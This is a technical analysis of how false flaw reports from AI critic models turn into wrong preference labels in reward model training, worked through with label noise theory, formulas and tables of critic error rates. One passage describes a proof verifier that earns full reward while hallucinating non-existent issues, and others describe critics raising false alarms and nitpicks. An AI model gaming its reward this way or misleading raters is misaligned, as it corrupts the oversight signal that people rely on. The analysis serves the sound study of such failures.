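# False-positive critiques and reward models: an analysis with label noise theory

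## How critiques enter reward model training, and what label noise means

Developers train language models partly on comparisons in which a rater judges two answers to the same question. Long or technical answers take time to check, so some developers give the rater help from a critic, a model that reads a question and an answer and reports flaws in the answer. A critic can report a flaw that is not there (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one (a miss). Label noise theory, the part of statistical learning theory that deals with partly wrong training labels, provides a way to work out how false alarms affect the final language model.

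Suppose a user asks for a Java method that returns the largest number in a non-empty list of integers. Answer A is correct and uses `Collections.max` from Java's standard library. Answer B loops through the list with a running maximum that starts at zero, so it returns 0 for a list of negative numbers. The critic wrongly flags A for calling an undefined method and flags nothing in B. A rater with a few minutes sees a reported bug only in A and picks B, which adds a comparison to the training data that labels the worse answer as better.

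The example is invented, but such errors occur. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) reports that language models rejected some correct functions with complaints about unseen code from the standard Java library. Misread statements were a more common reason, accounting for 19% of the wrong rejections. The prompt also affects how often correct code is rejected. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) compares a prompt for a verdict alone with one for a verdict, an explanation and a fix. In a batch of 100 programs, ten of them buggy, the longer prompt leads the reviewer to flag about two more of the 90 correct programs, an increase of roughly two percentage points. The reviewer catches nearly all the buggy programs with either prompt, so the longer one adds false alarms with almost no improvement in detection.

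### From preference labels to a trained model

A preference label records which of two answers a rater judged better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviews the standard procedure before modifying it. In that procedure, a language model produces two answers to each question x, and a rater picks one. Developers then train a reward model on the labels. The reward model is often a copy of the language model with one added layer that outputs a single number r(x, y), the score of answer y.

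The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects scores with choices:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, states that the difference in rewards "represents the log odds" that a labeler will prefer one response.

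Training adjusts the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a pair with recorded winner y_w and loser y_l, the logistic loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

When the reward model already scores the better answer in a pair 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a reversed one. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label moves the scores. At this gap, a correct label widens it with strength 0.12, while a reversed label narrows it with strength 0.88. One reversed label therefore cancels about seven correct ones, and the gap stops growing once about 12% of the labels on such pairs are reversed.

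The formula uses only the differences between scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a question changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. A critic's false alarms therefore do damage through the scores only when they lower competing answers to a question by different amounts.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater will also sometimes honestly prefer the lower-scoring answer, so a label that goes against the scores is not proof of an error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models labeling in two steps. The rater first forms a true preference, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, and an outside disturbance then reverses it with probability ε, called the flip rate. A misleading critique is one such disturbance. If p is the true probability that an answer wins, its probability of winning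 in the recorded data is (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

In the last stage developers train the policy, the language model that is to produce answers with high scores. Its objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference policy, normally the model at the start of this stage. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. The policy that maximises this objective has a closed form:

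π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The odds between two answers are thus the reference odds times exp(reward gap / β), and a small β magnifies small errors in the reward. With β = 0.1, a reward model that wrongly puts a sound answer 0.2 points lower relative to its rival divides the odds of that answer by about 7.4. Real training only approximates this optimum, so the formula gives the direction and rough scale of the effect. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and fits the policy itself to the preference labels with the same logistic loss, using β log(π / π_ref) as the reward.

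### Where a critique acts

A critique can inform a rater, it can go to the reward model as text, or its verdict can itself be the reward.

In the Java example, the critique enters training as advice to a rater, who may be a person or another AI model. Such advice changes ratings. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) took answers that a first rater had called flawless but in which OpenAI's critic model, CriticGPT, reported a problem. Contractors who saw the critique marked 24% of these answers down substantially, compared with 6% of "flawless" answers in a replication without critiques. The two groups differ somewhat because CriticGPT had selected the first, and the figures do not separate real flaws from false alarms.

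*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring the harm. Raters judged the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with various kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The analysis covers 280 sentences on which the checker had low confidence. When the checker was right, raters who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning were 86% accurate, against 71% for raters without help. When it was wrong, the same display made raters significantly less accurate than those without help. Showing only search results and quoted evidence gave part of the gain without the loss. The study supports a general finding of over-reliance, but it gives no flip rate for preference labels, because raters judged single sentences and the analysis pools false alarms with misses.

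Giving a critique to the reward model as text leaves the labels unchanged. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) attached a model-written critique to each answer in about 5,000 human comparisons and trained reward models on the longer texts. *MM-RLHF* (2025) describes a variant in which the reward model writes the critique itself and then uses it to score the answer. In both cases, a false-positive critique is an error in the input. The human preference label can still be correct, and training can teach the reward model to give an unreliable critic little weight. Bad critiques can still hurt accuracy, however. In one of Ye and colleagues' experiments, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy on code and reasoning pairs from 55% to 75%, while critiques from a small Llama 2 chat model lowered it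 to 43%. That reward model was sensitive to training settings, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Label noise theory does not cover this case directly, because it concerns errors in the recorded labels.

Some systems use the critic's verdict directly as the reward, with no rater in between. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that reads a mathematical proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a proof-writing model to maximise that score. If a rigorous proof receives 0 because of a gap that does not exist, its label is wrong in the strict sense, as in the Java comparison, except that the label applies to a single answer instead of a pair.

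They also identified a kind of false report that leaves the label intact. When trained on a flawed proof, the verifier could earn full marks by giving the correct low score while "hallucinating non-existent issues". Counting imaginary flaws in critiques therefore overstates the number of wrong verdicts. The relevant quantity for the label is the false-alarm rate a, the chance that the critic flags a sound answer.

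### Three kinds of label noise

Here y is the correct label of an example and ỹ is the recorded label. Models of label noise differ in which factors the probability of a mismatch can depend on.

Under uniform noise, every example has the same chance of a wrong label. For example, a rater might misclick in one comparison out of twenty, whatever the two answers contain. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists this as random classification noise and gives the usual condition that the noise rate stays below one half.

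Class-conditional noise depends only on the correct label. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, write the condition as P(ỹ | x, y) = P(ỹ | y). A critic whose verdict serves as the reward would meet this condition if it flagged 10% of sound answers and passed 30% of flawed ones, regardless of their content. The usual requirement, according to Diochnos, is that the two error rates sum to less than 1, so one of them may exceed one half. This model suits verdicts on single answers better than comparisons. In a comparison, the class is only whether the better answer comes first or second, and if the order is random, the two error rates will differ only when the rater or critic favours a position.

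With instance-dependent noise, the chance of error varies with the content of the example, even among examples with the same correct label. The critic in the Java case would produce this noise if it flagged half of the sound answers that call library code and almost none of the other sound answers. Its average false-alarm rate could still equal that of the class-conditional critic, so we couldn't distinguish the two by that average alone. Xu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that annotation errors are independent of content. Diochnos describes a milder form, Massart noise, in which the chance of a wrong label varies by example but always stays under a fixed bound below one half.

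What a learner can do about label noise depends on the kind of noise. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) summarises the theory for classifiers. A learner can ignore uniform noise and still approach the right classifier, and it can correct for class-conditional noise with losses that use the error rates to undo the bias. Instance-dependent noise has much less theory behind it. In experiments on image data, Islam and colleagues found that two popular training methods for noisy labels, Co-Teaching and DivideMix, failed on labels made wrong by degraded images in ways they did not when fallible raters caused similar levels of noise.

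### Nitpicks

A nitpick is an objection that gives too much weight to a real but trivial fault. McAleese and colleagues had contractors record "NITPICK" and "FAKE PROBLEM" separately when rating critiques, and one of their sample critiques shows why. The task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside a permitted directory. CriticGPT found a real security hole in the answer, but also objected that the function opened the file only for reading, ignoring users who might need to write to the file. That objection is true of the code, but the task had not asked for write access.

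If a rater reads a nitpick and prefers another answer, people can disagree about whether the label is wrong. Running the Java method shows whether the alleged bug exists, but no test can determine how much a missing write mode should count. Contractors in the CriticGPT study agreed less often on whether a critique contained nitpicks than on whether it named a known bug. Label noise theory assumes that a correct label exists, and for nitpicks that label depends on a judgment about how much the flaw matters.

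The same difficulty affects measured error rates. The wrong rejections counted in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* include some cases where the model objected to qualities other than correctness. A study that counted those cases separately would report fewer false alarms from the same critic.

### False alarms, misses and the vocabulary of verifiers

The phrase "false positive" has opposite meanings for critics and verifiers. For a critic, a positive result is a reported flaw, so a false positive is a false alarm. For a verifier, which decides whether an answer deserves a reward, a positive result is acceptance. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, therefore defines a false positive as rewarding an incorrect response and a false negative as rejecting a correct one. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses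 the same definitions for coding tasks.

Even research on code review is split on terminology. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports a high "false negative rate" for models that judge correct code to be faulty, while *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* calls the same event a false alarm. This report uses "false alarm" and "miss" because they are unambiguous, with the following meanings throughout.

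| Event | Term | Critic's vocabulary | Verifier's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sound answer draws a flag | False alarm | False positive | False negative |
| A flawed answer draws no flag | Miss | False negative | False positive |

The rates translate in the same way. Let s be the detection rate, the chance that the critic flags a flawed answer. A verifier's false-negative rate is then a, and its false-positive rate is 1 − s. Youden's index J, a standard summary of how informative a test is, equals s − a for the critic. Gupta and Joshi write it for verifiers as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, or 1 − (1 − s) − a, which is also s − a. A perfect critic has J = 1, and one that flags sound and flawed answers equally often has J = 0. The class-conditional critic described above, with s = 0.7 and a = 0.1, has J = 0.6. Requiring its two error rates to sum to less than 1 is the same as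 requiring J to be positive.

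## How a false flaw report becomes a wrong preference label

Whether a false alarm makes a preference label wrong depends on how the rater uses it. The model below assumes that the rater follows the critic's flags and has no other view of the answers. This assumption is a simplification for this analysis, not a result from the literature, but it lets us relate a critic's error rates to a reward model's scores in a few lines of arithmetic.

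### A rater who follows the flags

The critic reviews each of two answers and either flags it or does not. If only one answer is flagged, the rater prefers the other. If both or neither are flagged, the rater chooses by a fair coin toss.

Suppose one answer is sound and the other flawed. The critic flags the flawed answer with probability s, the detection rate, and the sound one with probability a, the false-alarm rate. If the two flags are independent, there are four cases.

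| Answers with a flag | Probability | Chance of a correct label | Probability when s = 0.8 and a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the flawed one | s(1 − a) | 1 | 0.64 |
| Only the sound one | a(1 − s) | 0 | 0.04 |
| Both | sa | ½ | 0.16 |
| Neither | (1 − s)(1 − a) | ½ | 0.16 |

Multiplying each probability by its chance of a correct label and adding up gives

P(correct label) = s(1 − a) + ½[sa + (1 − s)(1 − a)] = (1 + s − a) / 2 = (1 + J) / 2.

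The flip rate is then (1 − J) / 2, or half the sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. One more percentage point of false alarms therefore adds as many wrong labels as one more point of misses. For example, a critic with s = 0.8 and a = 0.5 produces the same share of wrong labels as one with s = 0.5 and a = 0.2.

The critic in the last column of the table has J = 0.6, so 80% of the labels are correct. Without false alarms, 90% would be correct. Eight of the ten percentage points lost come from pairs in which one answer has a false alarm and the other has a real flag, so the rater can no longer tell them apart. The other two come from pairs in which the false alarm is the only flag.

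AI judges also produce ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that four language models, comparing search passages in pairs, treated unacceptable passages as equal to the best ones in nearly a third of cases. The models rarely preferred the unacceptable passage. If a dataset has to record a winner for every pair, the labels for these ties are effectively random.

### From flip rate to score gap

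A reward model with enough labels on pairs of this sort sets the score gap to the log odds of the recorded choices:

gap = ln[(1 + J) / (1 − J)].

For s = 0.8 and a = 0.2, the sound answer wins 80% of the time and the gap is 1.39. If the false-alarm rate a rises to 0.5, the sound answer wins 65% of the time and the gap falls by more than half, to 0.62. The sound answer still scores higher, as it does whenever J is positive.

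Whether training helps at all depends more on how the reward model orders answers than on the size of the reward gaps between them. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly but gets the gaps wrong, the policy that maximises this reward minus the KL penalty still has a higher average true reward than the reference policy. The theorem assumes that training reaches the exact optimum, and it does not give the size of the improvement. With a fixed penalty, smaller gaps move the policy less.

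Measurements with random label errors show the same pattern. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, and trained two reward models on the altered data. The average score gap halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion. Random flips at rate ε multiply the distance between a choice probability and one half by 1 − 2ε, so for answers with close scores the gap should halve at about 25%, which is between the two measured values.

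Accuracy on pairs fell much less than the gap did. With 10% of labels reversed, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and for the smaller model it stayed above 61% with up to 30% reversed. A developer who tracked only accuracy could miss most of the change. The 10% and 30% figures count only the noise that Wu added, and the original labels also contain errors.

The index J matters in the same way when the critic's verdict is itself the reward. According to Gupta and Joshi, the expected verdict equals a constant plus J times the correct reward, and training methods that compare answers within a group cancel the constant. *Rate or Fate?* derives the same threshold for this case. The policy improves if J is positive, drifts if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative.

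### What the formula predicts for real critics

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested critics on tasks with checkable answers. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract logic puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. The paper's counts of right and wrong verdicts yield s and a for five critics. The last two columns below are the simple model's predictions, not measurements.

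| Critic | Task | s | a | J | Predicted correct labels | Share of wrong labels due to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 88% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 84% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 73% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Logic | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 73% | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Code | 0.47 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 71% | 8% |

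For all five critics, misses account for most of the predicted wrong labels. The logic figures are based on about 120 puzzles each, so their false-alarm rates come from one or two cases. Elasky and colleagues attribute the higher false-alarm rates on code to how easily a critic can invent a plausible error there. A critic can trace a program incorrectly and report the wrong output, and a reader who does not run the program may believe it. A false objection to a logic puzzle is harder to defend because the puzzle comes with several worked examples that contradict it.

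Although false alarms look like the smaller problem on these numbers, they can do more harm than you would expect from their average rate if they fall mostly on one kind of answer. The average rate does not show which answers they affect.

### Errors that depend only on position

Some uneven errors are harmless in this respect. Suppose a rater never errs when the better answer comes first but errs in 30% of pairs when it comes second. AI judges can also be sensitive to order. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, preferences reversed when two passages swapped places. The rater's errors are class-conditional noise with very unequal rates, but Nishimori and colleagues prove that this noise reduces to uniform noise.

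Their argument uses a symmetry of comparisons. Write the label as +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is. The training loss depends only on the label multiplied by the score difference r(first) − r(second). Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of both factors, so the product stays the same. A developer could swap a random half of all pairs, with their labels, and the loss would not change. After this shuffle the better answer comes first half the time, and errors are equally common in both positions. If the better answer originally came first in a share π of the pairs, and the flip rates were ε₁ when it came first and ε₂ when it came second, the uniform rate is

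πε₁ + (1 − π)ε₂.

The rate in the example above is 15% when the better answer comes first in half of the pairs. Nishimori and colleagues use the lemma to justify symmetric losses, a family of training losses that tolerate uniform noise.

The reduction holds only if the original order carries no information about the answers. Nishimori and colleagues mention an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. If GPT-4's answer always comes first, this bias has the form of a position error. Shuffling the pairs would equalise the average error rates of the two positions, but the errors would still fall on exactly the pairs where GPT-4's answer is worse. A reward model trained on these labels would learn to favour GPT-4's style. Nishimori and colleagues state that their analysis excludes noise that depends on the example, although they expect such noise in practice, for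 instance more errors on pairs of similar answers.

When the order of the answers is random, any asymmetry that biases the reward model must come from their content. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe content-dependent noise for simulated robots, where a rater compares two recorded movements. They replace the single flip rate with a function N(τ₁, τ₂), the chance that the label for that pair is reversed. Swapping the movements leaves N unchanged, so position plays no role. In one variant, N rises as the movements become more alike, so errors cluster among similar pairs.

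Wu's experiments show how much clustering can matter. Reversing 30% of the labels nearly eliminated the score gap when the reversed pairs were those with the smallest gaps, but left it largely intact when they were those with the largest.

### When the better answer loses

Now let the critic's error rates vary from answer to answer. If A is the better answer and B the worse one, write a(A) for the chance of a false alarm on A and s(B) for the chance that the critic flags B. The earlier derivation gives

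P(A wins) = (1 + s(B) − a(A)) / 2.

The order reverses when a(A) exceeds s(B), that is, when the critic is more likely to raise a false alarm on the better answer than to flag the worse one.

This can happen with a critic that is good on average. Suppose that a quarter of all sound programs call unfamiliar library code. The critic wrongly flags 65% of these and 5% of the other sound programs, for an average of 20%. Suppose also that a quarter of all flawed programs contain a subtle bug. The critic flags 50% of these and 90% of the other flawed programs, for an average of 80%. With random pairing, 80% of all labels are again correct. But in one pair out of sixteen, a sound program that calls unfamiliar library code is paired with a flawed program that contains a subtle bug, and the label is then correct only 42.5% of the time.

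With more labels of the same kind, the reward model would only converge on the wrong order for those pairs. If the noise were uniform with the same average flip rate, all of these pairs would keep their correct order.

Noise that depends on content does not always reverse the order. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that such noise leaves the best possible classifier unchanged for certain losses, and that a broad range of such noise preserves the ranking of examples by their probability of being positive. In the critic model, the order of a pair reverses when the flip rate exceeds one half, the rate at which a(A) equals s(B).

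The formula also implies that this rater more often prefers whichever of two answers has the lower flag rate, whatever the reason for the flags. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the reward model's fitted scores are higher for answers that the critic flags less often. The resulting ranking agrees with quality only to the extent that the critic's flags do.

### Two correct answers of different length

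The bias can arise even if the critic treats every statement alike. Suppose a user asks what to check before buying a used car. One answer makes 10 claims and the other makes 3, and all 13 claims are correct. The critic examines each claim separately and raises a false alarm on it with probability 0.03. An answer receives a flag if at least one of its claims draws a false alarm, so an answer with n claims has the flag rate

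1 − 0.97ⁿ.

This comes to 0.263 for the 10-claim answer and 0.087 for the 3-claim answer. The shorter answer wins (1 + 0.263 − 0.087) / 2 = 58.8% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.354 in its favour. All the claims in both answers are correct and equally likely to draw a false alarm, so the gap arises only because the longer answer gives the critic more chances to make a mistake.

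If users prefer the fuller answer, this case meets the reversal condition. The shorter answer contains no false statement for the critic to find, so the critic flags it at a rate of only 0.087, compared with 0.263 for the fuller answer.

It is unrealistic to assume that raters choose at random when both answers have the same number of flags, because they may prefer the fuller answer. Such ties make up about 70% of comparisons, mostly because neither answer has a flag. If raters choose the fuller answer in more than about 63% of ties, it wins overall. Below that level, the bias from false alarms outweighs the preference for fuller answers. The table shows how the result changes with the false-alarm rate per claim.

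| False-alarm rate per claim | Flag rate, 10 claims | Flag rate, 3 claims | Shorter answer wins, with coin tosses | Learned gap | Preference for the fuller answer that cancels the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.096 | 0.030 | 53.3% | 0.132 | 54% |
| 3% | 0.263 | 0.087 | 58.8% | 0.354 | 63% |
| 10% | 0.651 | 0.271 | 69.0% | 0.801 | 94% |

The bias toward shorter answers peaks at a false-positive rate of about 16% per claim, where the shorter answer wins 71% of comparisons. At higher rates, the critic also flags so many short answers that the gap between the flag rates for short and long answers narrows.

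The 3% is an assumption. The code critics in Elasky and colleagues' study wrongly flagged between 4% and 16% of correct programs, but those rates do not translate directly because a program is not a list of separate claims. Reward models can also favour longer answers, which could offset part of the gap in the example. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed, so a reward model trained on pure noise tended to favour longer answers. A correction that assumes uniform noise would widen the gap in the example, because it widens every gap.

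### What the model leaves out

The rater in the model treats all flags as equal. A real rater will not choose at random between an answer flagged for its wording and one flagged for a security hole. With s = 0.8 and a = 0.2, both answers have a flag in 16% of pairs. If false alarms always look minor and real flaws always look serious, the rater gets all of these pairs right, and the share of correct labels rises from 80% to 88%. If false alarms always look serious and real flaws always look minor, the share falls to 72%.

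Some systems penalize severe flaws more than minor ones. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), a critic grades each flaw as minor, moderate or severe, with penalties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, and the total penalty is capped at 0.15. Because of the cap, the critic can overrule the system's three main evaluators only in close cases. The cap helps less in the used-car example, because the scheme classes factual errors as severe, so a single falsely reported factual error would bring the full penalty.

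Correlation between the flags on the two answers in a pair does not change the result if the rater breaks ties with a fair coin. The sound answer's chance of winning is then one half plus half the difference between the two flag rates, however often the flags occur together. If raters favour one answer in ties, the correlation does matter, because it changes the number of ties. Such correlation is likely in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though the question's difficulty may explain part of it.

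Correlation within an answer matters more for the length example. If the critic has a 3% chance of falsely flagging every claim in an answer and otherwise falsely flags none, both answers have a 3% flag rate and the bias disappears. The 58.8% figure depends on the critic erring independently on each claim.

A developer might also try to remove false alarms by polling several critics. If three critics each wrongly flag 20% of sound answers and err independently, a majority of them wrongly flags only about 10%. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Studies of AI judges suggest that shared mistakes are common. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine judges carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. About half of these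 shared errors were false reports of a contradiction, which resemble false alarms shared by several critics.

Choosing critics from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured judges' errors on RewardBench, a test set of answer pairs. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as between Gemini models, but at only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open-weight one. The leading models were also more accurate, so a panel that mixed the two kinds would make more independent errors but lose some accuracy.

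Finally, raters can check the critic's reports. If a rater dismisses a share c of the false alarms and accepts a share k of the real flags, the false-alarm rate becomes (1 − c)a and the detection rate becomes ks. With s = 0.8 and a = 0.5, a rater who dismisses 60% of the false alarms and accepts 95% of the real flags gets 78% of the labels right, compared with 65% for one who accepts every flag. A rater who ignores half of all flags, real or false, halves J and gets only 57.5% right, which is worse than accepting them all.

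The AI judges in Elasky and colleagues' study differed widely in how much they checked. With a critic present, the Qwen3.5-35B judge worked through the program itself in 97% to 98% of the reviewed correct verdicts on code. The gpt-oss-20B judge did so in 16% to 31%, down from 67% to 82% without a critic. A language model classified the verdicts and no person checked its work, so the contrast between the judges is more reliable than the exact figures.

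A critic that raises false alarms does not necessarily increase wrong rejections overall. In the same study, the Qwen3.5-35B judge wrongly rejected a correct program in 4.7% of all cases without a critic and in 3.4% with the critic's review. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate fell from 3.7% to 3.2%. The critics' correct verdicts prevented more of these errors than their false alarms caused. The Qwen judge's prompt may have contributed, since it allowed rejection only with a specific failing input and a traced wrong output. The judges rated single answers, and the study did not train a model on their verdicts.

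People have done worse with AI help on hard items. In a later round of Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, the raters had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the whole test set had risen from 75% to 83%. On sentences where the AI was unsure, seeing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than working alone. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which the AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI got wrong. Participants who saw its outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Both results come from items selected because the AI was unsure, so they probably overstate how often raters would be misled across a whole dataset.

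## The view that the errors average out

The simplest way to deal with wrong preference labels is to train on them unchanged and collect more data. On this view, false alarms mislead raters, but the resulting errors have no consistent direction, so the correct labels outweigh them given enough data. Theory supports this view for uniform noise and some other kinds of error, and most experiments with random errors agree with it up to fairly high error rates. The same theory identifies errors that collecting more data does not overcome.

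### Why uniform noise leaves the best choice unchanged

Let η be the probability that the first answer in a pair wins under clean labels, and η̃ the probability that it wins in the recorded data. As noted earlier, random flips at rate ε multiply the distance from one half by 1 − 2ε:

η̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½).

When ε is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so η̃ is on the same side of one half as η. The best classifier predicts whichever answer wins more often, so it makes the same prediction with noisy labels as with clean ones. An answer that wins 70% of comparisons under clean labels wins 62% at a flip rate of 20%, and 54% at a flip rate of 40%.

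The majority of several independent labels is more reliable than a single label. Suppose one answer is clearly better and the flip rate is 30%. A single label is right 70% of the time, and the majority of 25 independent labels is right about 98% of the time. Developers rarely collect that many labels for one pair, but a reward model gets a similar effect by pooling labels from many pairs with similar features, as long as the errors on those pairs do not all favour the same kind of answer.

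Zhu and colleagues prove in "Ignorance Is Bliss" that label errors leave the best classifier unchanged even when the flip rate differs from pair to pair, as long as both possible labels on each pair have the same flip rate and that rate is below one half. No weaker condition guarantees this for every possible set of clean preferences. A critic could therefore cause 5% wrong labels on short programs and 45% on long ones without changing the best classifier, provided the errors on each pair were symmetric. If clean labels leave no doubt about which answer is better, the errors don't need to be symmetric, and the correct label only has to be more likely than the wrong one.

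### Relative signal strength

To measure how much of a clean preference survives in the noisy labels, Zhu and colleagues define the relative signal strength. For a choice between two answers it is

M = max{ (η̃ − ½) / (η − ½), 0 }.

M is 1 when the noisy labels favour the better answer as clearly as the clean ones do, and 0 when they favour neither answer or the wrong one. Uniform noise gives M = 1 − 2ε. For the rater who follows a critic's flags, the sound answer beats the flawed one with probability (1 + J)/2. Clean labels would always favour the sound answer, so M equals J whenever J is positive.

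If the false-alarm rate in the used-car example is 3% per claim, and the fuller answer would win 70% of comparisons under clean labels, it wins only 41.2% when raters choose at random on ties. The ratio is (0.412 − 0.5)/(0.7 − 0.5) = −0.44, so the signal strength is 0. If raters instead favour the fuller answer in 70% of ties, it wins 55.2% of comparisons and the signal strength is about 0.26, which means the two answers are ranked correctly but with only about a quarter of the clean-label margin.

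The second case also shows why symmetry matters. If each rater settled ties by honest preference, the fuller answer would win 70% of ties. The recorded label is wrong 24% of the time for raters who honestly prefer the fuller answer, and 6% of the time for those who prefer the shorter one. Both rates are well below one half. But if only 60% of raters honestly preferred the fuller answer, it would win just 48% of comparisons, and most of the noisy labels would be for the wrong answer.

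The result also depends on how often the critic errs. If 70% of ties go to the fuller answer, the signal strength is 0.72 when the critic's false-alarm rate is 1% per claim and 0 when the rate is 10%.

### The error that more labels cannot remove

Signal strength is the ratio of a classifier's extra error on noisy labels to its extra error on clean ones. In the used-car example, where the strength is 0.26, a classifier that picks the shorter answer is wrong on 70% of clean labels instead of 30%, an increase of 40 percentage points. On noisy labels, it is wrong 55.2% of the time instead of 44.8%, an increase of 10.4 points. A classifier that does nearly as well as possible on noisy labels therefore also does well on clean ones, wherever the strength is not too small.

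Zhu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let κ be a chosen threshold and u the share of pairs whose signal strength is κ or less. A learner that ignores the noise and simply makes as few mistakes as possible on n noisy labels has an expected excess error of at most

u + (1/κ) · √(V/n),

up to constant and logarithmic factors in the second term. Excess error means extra mistakes on clean labels compared with the best possible classifier, and V measures how flexible the learner's set of classifiers is. The bound assumes that this set contains the best classifier for the noisy data.

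They also prove a lower bound. In the worst case, any learner that sees only noisy labels has an excess error of at least

u/2 + a constant times (1/κ) · √(1/n).

The two bounds nearly match, so without further information no method can do much better in the worst case than one that ignores the noise. The second term in each bound shrinks as labels accumulate, so noise on these pairs does not limit the eventual accuracy of training. To keep that term at its noise-free size, a developer needs about 1/κ² times as many labels, or roughly 2.8 times as many at a strength κ of 0.6 and 15 times as many at 0.26.

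The main objection to training on the labels as they are is that the first term does not contain n. Where the signal strength is zero, two opposite sets of clean preferences can produce the same noisy labels. A learner with no other information can do no better than guess, which gives the u/2 in the lower bound. A learner that ignores the noise follows the labels and can be wrong on all of these pairs, though with enough data it still learns the pairs whose signal is weak but positive. According to another theorem in the paper, the remaining error is the share of cases in which the best classifier for noisy labels disagrees with the best classifier for clean labels.

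In the earlier example of a critic that often flags unfamiliar library code, the critic's errors made 20% of the labels wrong, but the wrong answer won more often than the right one in only one pair out of sixteen. The other pairs had signal strengths of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.85. With enough labels, a reward model could therefore order about 94% of the pairs correctly, but not the other 6%.

Measurements on images suggest that the region without signal can be small even when many labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues used CIFAR-10N, a set of images in ten classes labelled by people. About 40% of the labels in its noisiest version are wrong, yet they conjecture that the region covers at most 4% of the images, based on classifiers fitted to the clean and noisy labels. A linear classifier that used features from a network trained on unlabelled images, and was then trained on the noisy labels, reached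 95.7% accuracy, within a point of the best specialised method.

Preference labels offer less protection against random errors than labels with many classes. With ten classes, wrong labels can spread over nine alternatives, so the correct class can still be the most common one when most labels are wrong. A comparison has only one wrong label, so symmetric noise that flips half the labels leaves no signal. Zhu and colleagues also found that a large network overfitted when they trained all of it on the noisy labels. A reward model falls between these cases, because it starts from a pretrained language model but developers usually then adjust the whole network. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether it averages out random errors.

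### Random errors in reward models

Wu's experiments with randomly reversed labels partly support the view. Accuracy on pairs barely fell at moderate error rates, although the score gap shrank. But with 10% of the labels reversed, the reward model's preference flipped on 11% of pairs, even though accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. If both figures cover the same pairs, about 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right.

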